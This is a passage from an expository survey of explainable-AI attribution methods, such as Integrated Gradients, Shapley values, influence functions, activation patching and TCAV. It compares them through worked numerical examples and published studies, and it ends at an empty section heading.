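Several of these methods could belong to more than one family. Integrated Gradients calculates derivatives, but at constructed inputs, some of which may be as artificial as a half-covered photograph. DeepLIFT compares an input with a reference, as occlusion does, but calculates its scores in a backward pass. "Meaningful perturbations", a method by Fong and Vedaldi that Sarpong and Commey describe, combines removal with search because it looks for a small mask that lowers the output as much as possible. MAPLE, another method in their survey, uses decision trees to find the training examples most relevant to an input and then fits a linear surrogate to them.

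Kernel SHAP is the hardest to classify because its name covers both a quantity and a procedure. The quantity is the Shapley value, whose definition involves removing features. A program can estimate it by sampling orderings or by fitting a regression, and with enough runs both give the same numbers. Similarly, a program can compute the derivatives in a saliency map with a backward pass or approximate them by changing the digit's pixels one at a time. Sarpong and Commey credit an older framework, Quantitative Input Influence, with separating quantity from procedure by defining influence before addressing how to estimate it.

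CNIL's question, "what kind of calculation is used?", seems to be about the procedure. Classifying by procedure helps with estimating how much computation a method needs and what access it requires, but it would separate two estimates of the same Shapley value if they were computed differently. Classifying by the quantity calculated keeps them together and suits readers who want to know what the numbers mean. Kernel SHAP is then a removal method and LIME a surrogate method, even though both fit a weighted regression to the model's outputs for masked inputs. LIME's coefficients are defined only by the fit, so changing the weights changes what they measure.

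## Whether the kind of calculation predicts the explanation

Sorting methods by calculation would be most useful if methods that calculate in the same way also gave the same explanation. This can be tested only for the four families that return scores: differentiation, redistribution, removal and surrogates. The calculation determines at least the form of the explanation in the two families that return a counterfactual or a set of training images, but it determines much less among the scoring methods.

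### One input, four methods

Let the model be f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the input (2, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). The output is 6 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

Gradient times input, a simple differentiation method, multiplies each feature's derivative by the feature's value. The derivative is x₂ = 3 with respect to x₁ and x₁ = 2 with respect to x₂, so the scores are 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6. Integrated Gradients replaces each derivative with its average along the straight path from the baseline to the input. At fraction α of the distance, the input is (2α, 3α) and the derivatives are 3α and 2α, which average 1.5 and 1. The scores are therefore 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 3 × 1 = 3.

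In occlusion, setting either feature to zero lowers the output from 6 to 0, so both features score 6. For Shapley values, the first feature added contributes 0 and the second contributes 6. Each feature is added first in half of the orderings, so both score the average, 3.

Gradient times input therefore agrees with occlusion, and Integrated Gradients agrees with Shapley values. Each pair combines a differentiation method with a removal method, while the two differentiation methods disagree with each other, as do the two removal methods. Which methods agree depends on the model. The scores below are all for the input (2, 3) and a zero baseline.

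| Method | 2x₁ + x₂ | x₁² + x₂² | x₁x₂ | x₁²x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (4, 3) | (8, 18) | (6, 6) | (24, 12) |
| Integrated Gradients | (4, 3) | (4, 9) | (3, 3) | (8, 4) |
| Occlusion | (4, 3) | (4, 9) | (6, 6) | (12, 12) |
| Shapley values | (4, 3) | (4, 9) | (3, 3) | (6, 6) |

All four methods give the same result for the linear model. When each feature has its own curve, as in x₁² + x₂², only gradient times input gives a different result, because it uses only the slope at the input, which is steeper than the average slope along the path to it. In the product, the features interact, and occlusion credits the whole interaction to each feature, while Shapley values divide it between them. The last model has both curves and an interaction, and each method gives a different result for it.

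*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) rewrites occlusion as an average gradient. If x₁ moves from 0 to 2 while x₂ stays at 3, the output changes by 2 times the average derivative with respect to x₁ over that range. Integrated Gradients also averages gradients, but it moves all the features together, while occlusion moves one at a time. For the product x₁x₂, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 3 over the whole range, so its average equals its value at the input, and occlusion gives the same result as gradient times input.

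### When gradient and redistribution methods coincide

Ancona and colleagues compare gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with two redistribution methods, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and LRP with the small constant ε. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies the weights along each path through the network and, at every nonlinear unit, the derivative of that unit's function. They prove that replacing this derivative with another quantity, g, turns the same procedure into the redistribution methods. If σ is the unit's function, z its input and z′ its input when the network receives the baseline, then

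- g = σ′(z) for gradient times input,
- g = σ(z)/z for LRP,
- g = (σ(z) − σ(z′))/(z − z′) for DeepLIFT.

The last step is to multiply by the input, or for DeepLIFT by the input's difference from the baseline. The result holds for networks built from weighted sums, each followed by a function of one variable, but not for networks that multiply units together. The proof for LRP also requires that a unit's bias can receive some of the relevance and that ε is small enough to ignore.

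For a ReLU, σ(z)/z equals the derivative, since both are 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. LRP is therefore the same as gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs. LRP is also the same as DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if no unit adds a constant and every unit's function is zero at zero, because the baseline then leaves every unit at zero. When both sets of conditions hold, all three methods give the same scores, and so does Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. Scaling the input to such a network by a positive factor scales every unit's activation by the same factor, so no ReLU switches on or off between the baseline and the input, and the derivatives stay constant.

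The loan network has ReLUs but also added constants, so it meets only the condition for the first equality. Ana's derivatives are zero, so gradient times input assigns zero to her income and savings. LRP also assigned them zero when the constant was counted as a contributor. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both assigned them 0.6 and 0.4. Again, each pair of matching results comes from methods in different families.

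LRP can differ from the other methods when a unit's activation function is not zero at an input of zero. The sigmoid σ, for example, is 0.5 there, so at z = 0.01 the ratio σ(z)/z is about 50, although the derivative never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP then concentrated its scores on a few features and gave no meaningful result.

There is no comparable equality theorem for DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients in networks with added constants. DeepLIFT takes the average slope of each unit separately and multiplies these averages together, which generally differs from averaging the slope of the whole network. The difference can be large where a network multiplies units. Ancona and colleagues give the example

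h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂).

At (3, 2) the output is 4. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives 8/3 and 4/3, which add up to 4. DeepLIFT, with ordinary derivatives at the multiplication, gives 4 and 4, which add up to 8, twice the output.

Their most general result concerns sensitivity-n. A method has this property if, for every set of n features, the scores of those features add up to the drop in output when all n are set to zero. They prove that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion have it for every n if and only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task, in which case all five are equivalent. In the product example, setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 6, and so does setting both. The property therefore requires scores of 6 and 6 for n = 1, but scores that total 6 for n = 2. Occlusion meets the first requirement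 and Integrated Gradients the second, but no pair of scores meets both.

The proof assumes that any nonlinear model has two features that interact, but x₁² + x₂² is nonlinear and its features do not interact. On this model, occlusion and Integrated Gradients satisfy the property for every n, and gradient times input is the only one of the five methods that does not. Disagreement between removing features one at a time and removing them together therefore comes from interaction rather than from nonlinearity itself.

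Ancona and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. For each n, they drew a hundred random sets of n features and correlated each set's summed scores with the drop in output when those features were removed. They averaged the results over about a thousand inputs per data set. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had very similar results, except on an LSTM, a sequence network that multiplies units. Occlusion did best for the few most important features and steadily worse as n grew. All the methods were equivalent on a shallow network that classified film reviews, because each word contributed to the output almost independently of the others.

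In another example, Integrated Gradients highlighted the empty middle of a handwritten 0 and occlusion did not. Blank pixels could receive a score because the background had the value −1 and the baseline was 0. Deleting pixels in the occlusion order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients order had the larger effect. Deleting a single middle pixel had little effect while its neighbours remained.

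### Explanations as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, bring differentiation, removal and surrogate methods under one definition. Let x₀ be the input to be explained and ξ a random disturbance of it. An explanation is the simple model g that minimises the expected mismatch with f around x₀:

g* = the g in G with the smallest E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)],

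where G is the set of allowed simple models and ℓ is the measure of mismatch. For the eight methods they cover, g is linear and its coefficients are the scores. The methods differ only in how they disturb the input and how they measure mismatch.

In Han and colleagues' first theorem, mismatch is the squared difference between the gradients of f and g. If the disturbance is normally distributed noise added to the input, the best g is SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. As the noise shrinks to zero, SmoothGrad becomes the plain gradient. If the disturbance instead multiplies the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1, the best g is Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. Narrowing that range towards 1 gives gradient times input.

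For the product, multiplying the input by ξ makes the gradient of f with respect to the feature multipliers (6ξ, 6ξ). The closest fixed pair of numbers is the average of this gradient over ξ, which is (3, 3) if ξ ranges evenly from 0 to 1 and about (6, 6) if ξ stays close to 1. The two answers from the beginning of this section therefore come from the same measure of mismatch over different neighbourhoods.

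A second theorem covers masks of zeros and ones, with squared error as the mismatch. The weights given earlier then produce LIME or Kernel SHAP. Masks that pick out one feature at a time produce occlusion, although g then has to match the drop in output instead of the output itself. DeepLIFT, LRP and Grad-CAM do not fit the definition. DeepLIFT and LRP do not fit because they can produce different scores for two networks that compute the same function, as Sundararajan and colleagues illustrated with p and q.

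The definition also makes an unexpected match easy to check. C-LIME, a variant of LIME, adds normal noise to the input and fits a linear regression to the outputs, so it needs no access to the model's derivatives. Near (2, 3) the product is

(2 + ξ₁)(3 + ξ₂) = 6 + 3ξ₁ + 2ξ₂ + ξ₁ξ₂.

With independent noise, the last term is uncorrelated with ξ₁ and ξ₂, so a regression on enough samples gives the coefficients 3 and 2, which are the derivatives. Agarwal and colleagues proved the general result that C-LIME and SmoothGrad converge to the same explanation.

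Han and colleagues then prove that no explanation is best everywhere. Let d be the smallest worst-case mismatch, over all possible inputs, that any simple model in G can achieve. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood of x₀, its largest mismatch on some other neighbourhood is at least d. The only condition on ℓ is that it be zero exactly when f and g agree on the neighbourhood. They construct the bad neighbourhood by drawing a line from x₀ to the point where the explanation is most wrong.

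For example, when both features lie between 0 and 1, any linear explanation a + bx₁ + cx₂ of the product is off by at least 0.25 at one or more corners of the square. The sum of its errors at (0, 0) and (1, 1), minus the sum of its errors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), is always 1 in size because a, b and c cancel, so the four errors cannot all be smaller than 0.25 in size. The value of d for the absolute error is 0.25.

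The theorem is trivial when d is zero, which happens when the model itself belongs to G. It is also weaker than the name "no free lunch theorem" might suggest, because it guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists somewhere, perhaps far from x₀ and full of inputs that never occur. One explanation could still be better than its rivals on every neighbourhood that a user cares about. The theorem does exclude a ranking of methods that ignores the neighbourhood.

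Han and colleagues propose choosing a method whose explanation recovers the model whenever the model is simple enough to belong to G. For a linear model with continuous inputs, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME recover the weights. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. An example from Ancona and colleagues casts doubt on whether returning these products is a fault. Suppose that two investments produce a final capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second. An investor can use the weights, 1.05 and 10, to decide where to put the next dollar. The products, 105,000 and 10,000, are the amounts that each investment contributed to the final 115,000. The weights and the products rank the investments in opposite orders, but both rankings are correct because they answer different questions.

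In Han and colleagues' tests, this distinction predicted the similarity between explanations better than the families did. They explained 100 predictions per model on two data sets, one on life expectancy by country and one on home-equity loans. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient gave similar explanations. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input formed a second cluster, although they include removal, surrogate and differentiation methods.

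### Choices within the removal family

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, find that 26 methods work by removing features, and describe each by three choices: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises a feature's influence. Occlusion replaces a feature with zero, examines the prediction, and measures influence by removing one feature at a time. PredDiff differs from occlusion only in how it removes a feature, which is by averaging over plausible values of that feature given the others. RISE differs from occlusion only in its summary, which is the average output over the masks that keep the feature.

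The permutation test, which shuffles a feature's values across a data set, uses the same basic operation as occlusion but different replacement values. It also examines a different behaviour, the model's error over the whole data set, which makes it a global method. Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining such choices.

Knowing that a method removes features, and even what it replaces them with, is not enough to predict its scores. In the product example, with zero as the replacement, removing each feature from the full input gives (6, 6), while adding each feature to an empty input gives (0, 0). For two features, the Shapley value is the average of these, (3, 3), and RISE also gives 3 to each.

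The replacement values matter just as much. Changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes the occlusion scores to 3 and 4, and both the Shapley values and the Integrated Gradients scores to 2 and 3. Gradient times input still matches occlusion only if the user multiplies the gradient by the input's difference from the baseline instead of by the input itself.

Sarpong and Commey similarly list five choices for attribution methods in general: what absence means, what the reference is, which path leads from it to the input, which altered inputs count as near, and what quantity the method passes back through the network. If the calculation axis recorded choices like these, a reader could predict agreement between methods far better than from the name of a family, but the list of categories would be longer.

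### Two kinds of Shapley value

Explanations from a single method can also disagree, even with the same model, input and formula. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare the two ways of filling in absent features described earlier. They call the version that ignores correlations interventional and the conditional version observational. The two are the same if the features are independent.

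Suppose that the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. Both features have a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.8. The input is (1, 1). The expected output is 0 when neither feature is known and 1 when x₁ is known, whether or not x₂ is known too. The versions differ only when x₂ alone is known. Drawing x₁ independently of x₂ gives it an expected value of 0, while drawing it conditional on x₂ = 1 gives it an expected value of 0.8.

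The interventional Shapley values are

φ₁ = ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 1 and φ₂ = ½[(0 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0,

and the conditional values are

φ₁ = ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.6 and φ₂ = ½[(0.8 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.4.

Both pairs add up to 1. For this input and any correlation ρ, the conditional values are 1 − ρ/2 and ρ/2. Two perfectly correlated features therefore receive equal credit even if the model uses only one of them.

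Chen and colleagues use health records from 25,535 people to demonstrate the effect. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. Interventional Shapley values gave body mass index no importance. Conditional values gave it some importance, and including it in the explanation lowered the other features' scores. This could help detect a model that relies on stand-ins for a forbidden feature, although they note that ordinary correlation analysis could do so too.

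*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) considers such credit misleading. Its example is a binary model that copies x₁ and ignores a correlated x₂. The interventional value of x₂ in this model is zero.

Chen and colleagues defend the interventional version for learning about the model and the conditional version for learning about the data, and they test each in an application. On loan data, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. But in a linear model, an interventional Shapley value is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average, so the test nearly repeats the definition. The other test used measurements of 1,000 genes and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because the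 fitted model used only some of the genes in each correlated group. When they fitted a model that spread its weights over such groups, the interventional ranking improved as well. The choice between the versions therefore matters less when the training procedure spreads weight across correlated features.

*GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement between explanations to interactions in the model, as in the product, and to dependence between features, as in the x₁ model. It presents a method for finding regions of the feature space where explanations agree. In one of its examples, a feature enters the model only through the term 2x₄, but conditional removal still gives that feature a nonlinear effect because it is correlated with another feature.

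### Measured disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Most judged disagreement by which features ranked highest, what order they were in and whether they counted for or against the result. All but one said that the raw scores of different methods were not directly comparable.

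Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four compare the k highest-scoring features of two explanations. Feature agreement is the proportion of these features that appear in both lists. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if it has the same position and sign. For example, if one method lists income, savings and age, and another lists savings, income and debt, their feature agreement is 2/3 but their rank agreement is 0. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. One uses rank correlation, and the other is the proportion of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

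They applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients) to four data sets: criminal defendants with 7 features each, German loan applicants with 20, news sentences, and photographs. For the defendants and applicants, they trained four kinds of model: logistic regression, a neural network and two kinds of tree model. Of these four, they applied the gradient methods only to the first two, because tree models have no usable gradients.

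For the defendants, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. The other four pairs of gradient methods disagreed strongly. For logistic regression, this pattern follows from the formulas. Every derivative is the feature's weight times a common factor, so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad both rank features by weight. With a zero baseline, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both rank them by weight times value. For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank low the features that the other ranked high. The methods disagreed even more for the loan applicants, perhaps because there were more features to rank.

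Feature agreement looks better on the defendants, but it cannot fall below 0.6 there, because Krishna and colleagues used the top 5 of 7 features and any two such lists share at least 3. Random lists would average about 0.71.

On the news sentences, the comparison covered the top 11 words, a quarter of the average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which indicates very weak agreement rather than none, since chance alone would produce only about 0.02. The plain gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words, compared with about 25% expected by chance. Gradient methods generally agreed more with each other than with LIME or Kernel SHAP.

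The photographs gave the opposite result. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because LIME and Kernel SHAP scored large regions and the gradient methods scored single pixels. For the same reason, the study does not compare methods across the two groups for photographs.

Methods of the same family therefore did not consistently agree more often than methods of different families. Gradient methods formed a group on text, split into two pairs on the records of defendants, and were almost unrelated on photographs. Sarpong and Commey summarise the study as finding a median rank correlation below 0.5, but Krishna and colleagues' text gives no overall median. With results as far apart as 0.001 and 0.90, a single average would be a poor guide to any particular pair.

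A further 25 participants, roughly half of them academics, each compared five pairs of explanations of the network's predictions about defendants. They judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases, even though, according to the paper's appendix, Krishna and colleagues had chosen for each pair the defendant on whom the two methods' rankings agreed best. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the times it was offered and gradient times input 7%. Their reasons included that a method's paper was newer, that its theory was better, or that its explanation matched their intuition more closely.

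The paper's often repeated figure, that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements between explanations arbitrarily or don't know how to resolve them, is based on only the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two proposed measuring how well the explanation matched the model.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responds to disagreement between explanation methods by making agreement part of the model's training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods agree. Ancona and colleagues' theorem suggests that training could increase agreement by making the model more nearly linear. Agreement produced this way would result from changing the model, so it would not be evidence that the methods had explained the original model correctly.

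More recent work finds that the choice of model, as well as the choice of method, can affect the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compared models with the same predictive behaviour across 24 data sets. Feature scores were similar for models of the same class, such as two tree-based models, but much less similar for a tree-based and a linear model trained on the same data.

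This can happen without any error by the explanation method. For example, if two features always have the same value in the data, the models x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 make identical predictions. At the input (1, 1), with standard normal features as before, their interventional Shapley values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The conditional Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5) for all three, so they do not show that the models use different features.

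## The object a method inspects

CNIL's second question, "what is being looked at?", has at least five possible answers. A method may look at the features of the input, the training examples, the activations inside the network, the components that produce those activations, or the whole input-output function. An activation is a number that exists only while the network processes a particular input. Researchers also study weighted combinations of activations, which they call directions. A component is a lasting part of the network, such as a unit, a layer or an attention head (a part of a language model that moves information between words). Several connected components form a circuit. The input-output function pairs every possible input with its output, regardless of how the network computes that output.

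Two networks can compute the same function with different components. The networks p and q do, and DeepLIFT gave them different scores. Giving different scores is a fault in a method meant to describe the function, but not in one meant to describe the network, because p and q compute their outputs differently.

### What "the model" refers to

"The network" can mean several things. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) distinguishes three things a person might know about a computational system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

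Creel argues that a person can understand a program's algorithm, its code or a particular run without understanding the other two. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey found coding errors by computing the same function with two standard cosmology packages and comparing the results, so they had known the algorithm without knowing exactly what the code did. Correct code can also go wrong in a particular run. For example, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and inspecting the algorithm or the code would not reveal this.

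A machine-learning system has at least two algorithms, the one that guides training and the one that training produces. The developers of a neural network know the first in full because they wrote it. According to Creel, they still lack functional transparency if they cannot tell why the units' responses to an image together produce the label "dog".

Creel credits LIME with partial functional transparency because it lists the factors that mattered to one decision. She classifies a different technique under run transparency. Google researchers used it to generate pictures of the features a network detects. The pictures of dumbbells included arms, and the researchers inferred that the network's training images might not have included any dumbbells without an arm holding them. This inference concerns the training run, but "run transparency" could also mean knowing what happened when the network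 processed a particular photograph.

Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers sometimes apply "transparency" to the computational elements of an AI model and sometimes to the model itself. The difference also matters in law. Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, compare AI to a vehicle. If asked how transparent the vehicle is, engineers would think of the pistons and how they fit into the engine, while legislators would think of what the driver knows about starting, steering and stopping.

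### Similar and influential training examples

Methods that inspect the same object can measure different things about it. Suppose that a model has three training values, 1, 2 and 6, and always predicts their mean, which is 3. A method that explains the prediction by the most similar training value would select 2, while one that uses the value whose removal changes the prediction most would select 6. Removing 6 and retraining moves the prediction to 1.5, a change of 1.5. Removing 1 changes it by 1, and removing 2 moves it only to 3.5, a change of 0.5. When a model predicts the mean, the training value nearest the prediction always has the least effect on it.

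Retrieving similar examples, the method described earlier for handwritten digits, answers the question about similarity. Leave-one-out retraining answers the question about effect, but it requires training the model again for every example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the same effect without retraining. They start from a model whose parameters θ̂ minimise the average loss over n training examples, where the loss L(z, θ) measures the model's error on example z. They then give z a little extra weight ε and ask how the best parameters would move. The answer is

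dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂),

where ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The gradient gives the direction in which z pulls the parameters, and H measures how strongly the training data as a whole resist. Removing z amounts to setting ε to −1/n. By the chain rule, the effect of the extra weight on the loss at a test input is

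I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

A positive value means that giving z more weight would make the prediction worse. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the opposite sign convention, so a positive score there means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence.

For the mean, the loss is ½(θ − z)², its gradient is θ − z, and H is 1. The estimated change in the prediction from removing z is therefore (3 − z)/3, which is −1 for the value 6, about 0.33 for 2 and about 0.67 for 1. These estimates put the three values in the correct order, but each is two-thirds of the true change because the formula extends the effect of a tiny change in weight to a complete removal. The exact divisor is n − 1 rather than n, so the error almost disappears in a large data set.

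The Hessian, H, is the hardest part to compute because it would have 3.6 × 10¹⁵ entries for a network with 60 million parameters. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by directly approximating the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient. They compute this product once per test input, then multiply it by each training example's gradient to get that example's score.

A training example's influence on a prediction can differ greatly from its similarity to the test example. In a model that told handwritten 1s from 7s, ranking training images by their overlap with a test image of a 7 made every other 7 look helpful, because pixel values are never negative, but many of those 7s were harmful. Influence also gives more weight to examples that the model fits badly, so outliers can dominate.

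### What influence functions estimate in a neural network

The derivation assumes that training reached the single best set of parameters. For a logistic regression on digits, where this holds, Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining. Neural networks usually have many equally good solutions, and developers often stop training early. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) finds that the estimates match retraining poorly in these cases and divides the mismatch into five parts.

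Three of the five parts account for most of the difference. Retraining from scratch can end at a different solution from retraining that starts at the current parameters. Programs also add a constant λ to the diagonal of the Hessian to make it invertible, which penalises movement away from the current parameters. If the original training stopped early, retraining without an example also continues the unfinished training, which changes the network for reasons unrelated to that example. The other two parts, from the linear approximation and from solving the equations inexactly, were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

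Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate what would happen if the network became worse at one example while its parameters and its other predictions stayed close to what they are now. This quantity, called the proximal Bregman response function, differs from the effect of retraining without the example. For the mean with λ = 1, the influence formula predicts that removing 6 will move the prediction by −0.5. Solving the penalised problem exactly gives −0.6, but retraining gives −1.5.

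*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the same target for language models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the modified formula as exact for that target. The formula is exact for the rate of change at ε = 0, but it only approximates the effect of removing a whole example, as the gap between −0.5 and −0.6 shows.

These two quantities belong to different objects in Creel's sense. Retraining from scratch examines the learning algorithm, which is the relevant object for people who want to know whether a company's model would be any different without their photographs. The penalised version examines the particular network that the algorithm produced. A developer who wants to know which examples that network relies on needs this second object, and may be unable to examine the first anyway. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying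 View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) considers the common case where an investigator has the finished model but not the training procedure. It redefines the task as measuring how sensitive the model is to training examples, and proposes further training of the finished model, suitably adjusted and averaged, as the standard for judging estimates.

### Activation patching

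Researchers can find out which components matter to an output by changing a component's activation and observing the effect. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, called activation patching or causal tracing, as three runs of the model. Researchers could use it, for example, to find which components matter when a language model completes "The Louvre is in the city of" with "Paris".

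1. In the clean run, the program gives the model the sentence and stores every activation. Say the probability of "Paris" is 0.8.
2. In the corrupted run, it adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Louvre". The probability falls to 0.1.
3. In the restored run, it repeats the corrupted run but overwrites one component's activation with the stored clean value, and lets the later layers compute as usual. Say the probability rises to 0.45.

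This component recovered (0.45 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.5 of what the noise destroyed. The program repeats the third run for every component of interest, and can repeat the whole procedure with fresh noise to get a steadier average.

Patching can also put a corrupted activation into the clean run, which can give a different result from restoring a clean activation in the corrupted run. Suppose that an output is the larger of two activations, both of which are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Restoring either one recovers the whole output, but corrupting either one in the clean run changes nothing. Each activation therefore looks all-important in the first test and irrelevant in the second, because restoration tests whether a component is sufficient and corruption tests whether it is necessary. The user also has to choose what to replace an activation with. Zhang and colleagues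 list options including zero, the average over a data set, noise, and the value from another input. Occlusion involves a similar choice of what to cover a pixel with.

A large model has too many components to patch one by one, so attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For each activation, it multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted values by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation in the corrupted run. The estimate fails when the derivative changes between those two values. For example, if the output is min(1, a) and the activation a is 0 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run, patching gives an effect of 1, but the estimate is 2.

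Circuit searches apply the same operations to the connections between components. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each connection that barely affects the model's predictions, replacing the activations it carried with corrupted ones. Edge attribution patching instead scores every connection with the gradient estimate and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

### Concept activation vectors

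Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method by Kim and colleagues, inspects directions rather than components. To test whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, we run images of striped things and random images through the network and record the activations of one layer. We then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

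Next, we run images of zebras through the network. For each image x, with activations a(x) in the chosen layer, we calculate how the zebra score S changes if the activations move slightly towards "striped":

D(x) = ∇S(a(x)) · v.

The TCAV score is the proportion of zebra images for which D(x) is positive. For example, in a layer with two units, striped images might give activations such as (3, 1) and (3, 2), and random images (1, 1) and (1, 2). The first unit alone separates the two sets, and v is (1, 0). If the gradients for four zebra images are (0.5, 0.1), (0.2, −0.4), (0.01, 0.9) and (−0.3, 0.2), their dot products with v are 0.5, 0.2, 0.01 and −0.3. Three of the four are positive, so the score is 3/4. The third image counts as much as the first, although its derivative is one-fiftieth as large.

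Any two sets of images will give a direction, even if neither set has anything to do with stripes. The user therefore repeats the procedure with other random sets and checks that the scores for stripes differ consistently from the scores for directions learned only from random images.

If the classifier separates the two sets well, the layer encodes stripes in some form, but the zebra score might still not depend on them. Only the derivative shows whether the score depends on the direction v. This direction also depends on the images the user chose. If most of the striped images were of clothing, v may point partly towards clothing.

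### Three calculations applied to three objects

Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers who study input features, training examples and model components have developed much the same techniques under different names. Their paper, which also appeared as a 2025 workshop paper titled *Building Bridges, Not Walls*, sorts attribution methods by calculation and by object. The table below gives one method for each combination.

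| Calculation | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Activation patching |
| Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

The methods in the bottom row are the most alike. Like LIME, Datamodels and COAR fit a linear model to the outputs for random masks. In Datamodels, each mask selects which training examples to keep, and the program trains a new model on each selection. In COAR, the mask selects which components to leave working. Datamodels takes far more computation, because a thousand masks require a thousand trainings, while LIME and COAR need only a thousand runs.

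The methods in the gradient row have less in common. Integrated Gradients differentiates the output with respect to the input, and attribution patching does so with respect to activations. Influence functions multiply two gradients with respect to the parameters, one for a training example and one for the test input, with the inverse Hessian between them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the three areas compute gradients for different purposes.

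Their version of the grid divides the three calculations into eight finer ones, and three of its 24 cells are empty. They regard two of the gaps as research opportunities: applying second derivatives to components, and applying alternatives to the Shapley value to components. They consider the third, learning a mask over training examples, less promising because the program would have to learn the mask and the model together. They also suggest, without proof, that methods for training examples and components might be local approximations, as Han and colleagues proved for eight feature methods. For training examples, the methods would approximate the model's parameters as a function of the data.

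The position paper argues that bringing feature, data and component attribution together could help people correct models and enforce rules, though it argues for these benefits more than it measures them. If a model is biased, feature attribution might identify the input patterns responsible, data attribution might trace them to training examples, and component attribution might locate the part to adjust. One view can also miss what another reveals, as when the feature scores look harmless but a group of units encodes a biased pattern. The paper also reports the opposing view that the three areas have done well separately and may continue to.

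The grid is good evidence that calculation and object are separate axes, since almost every combination exists. It cannot show how evenly methods are spread, because Zhang and colleagues chose methods that fit. For example, they leave out data attribution by reinforcement learning, and they do not count sparse autoencoders, which are used to find new components, as attribution methods in the strict sense. Their table also omits TCAV and the retrieval of similar training examples, and it has no column for the input-output function as a whole, which is the object of a global surrogate.

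### Scoring several objects at once

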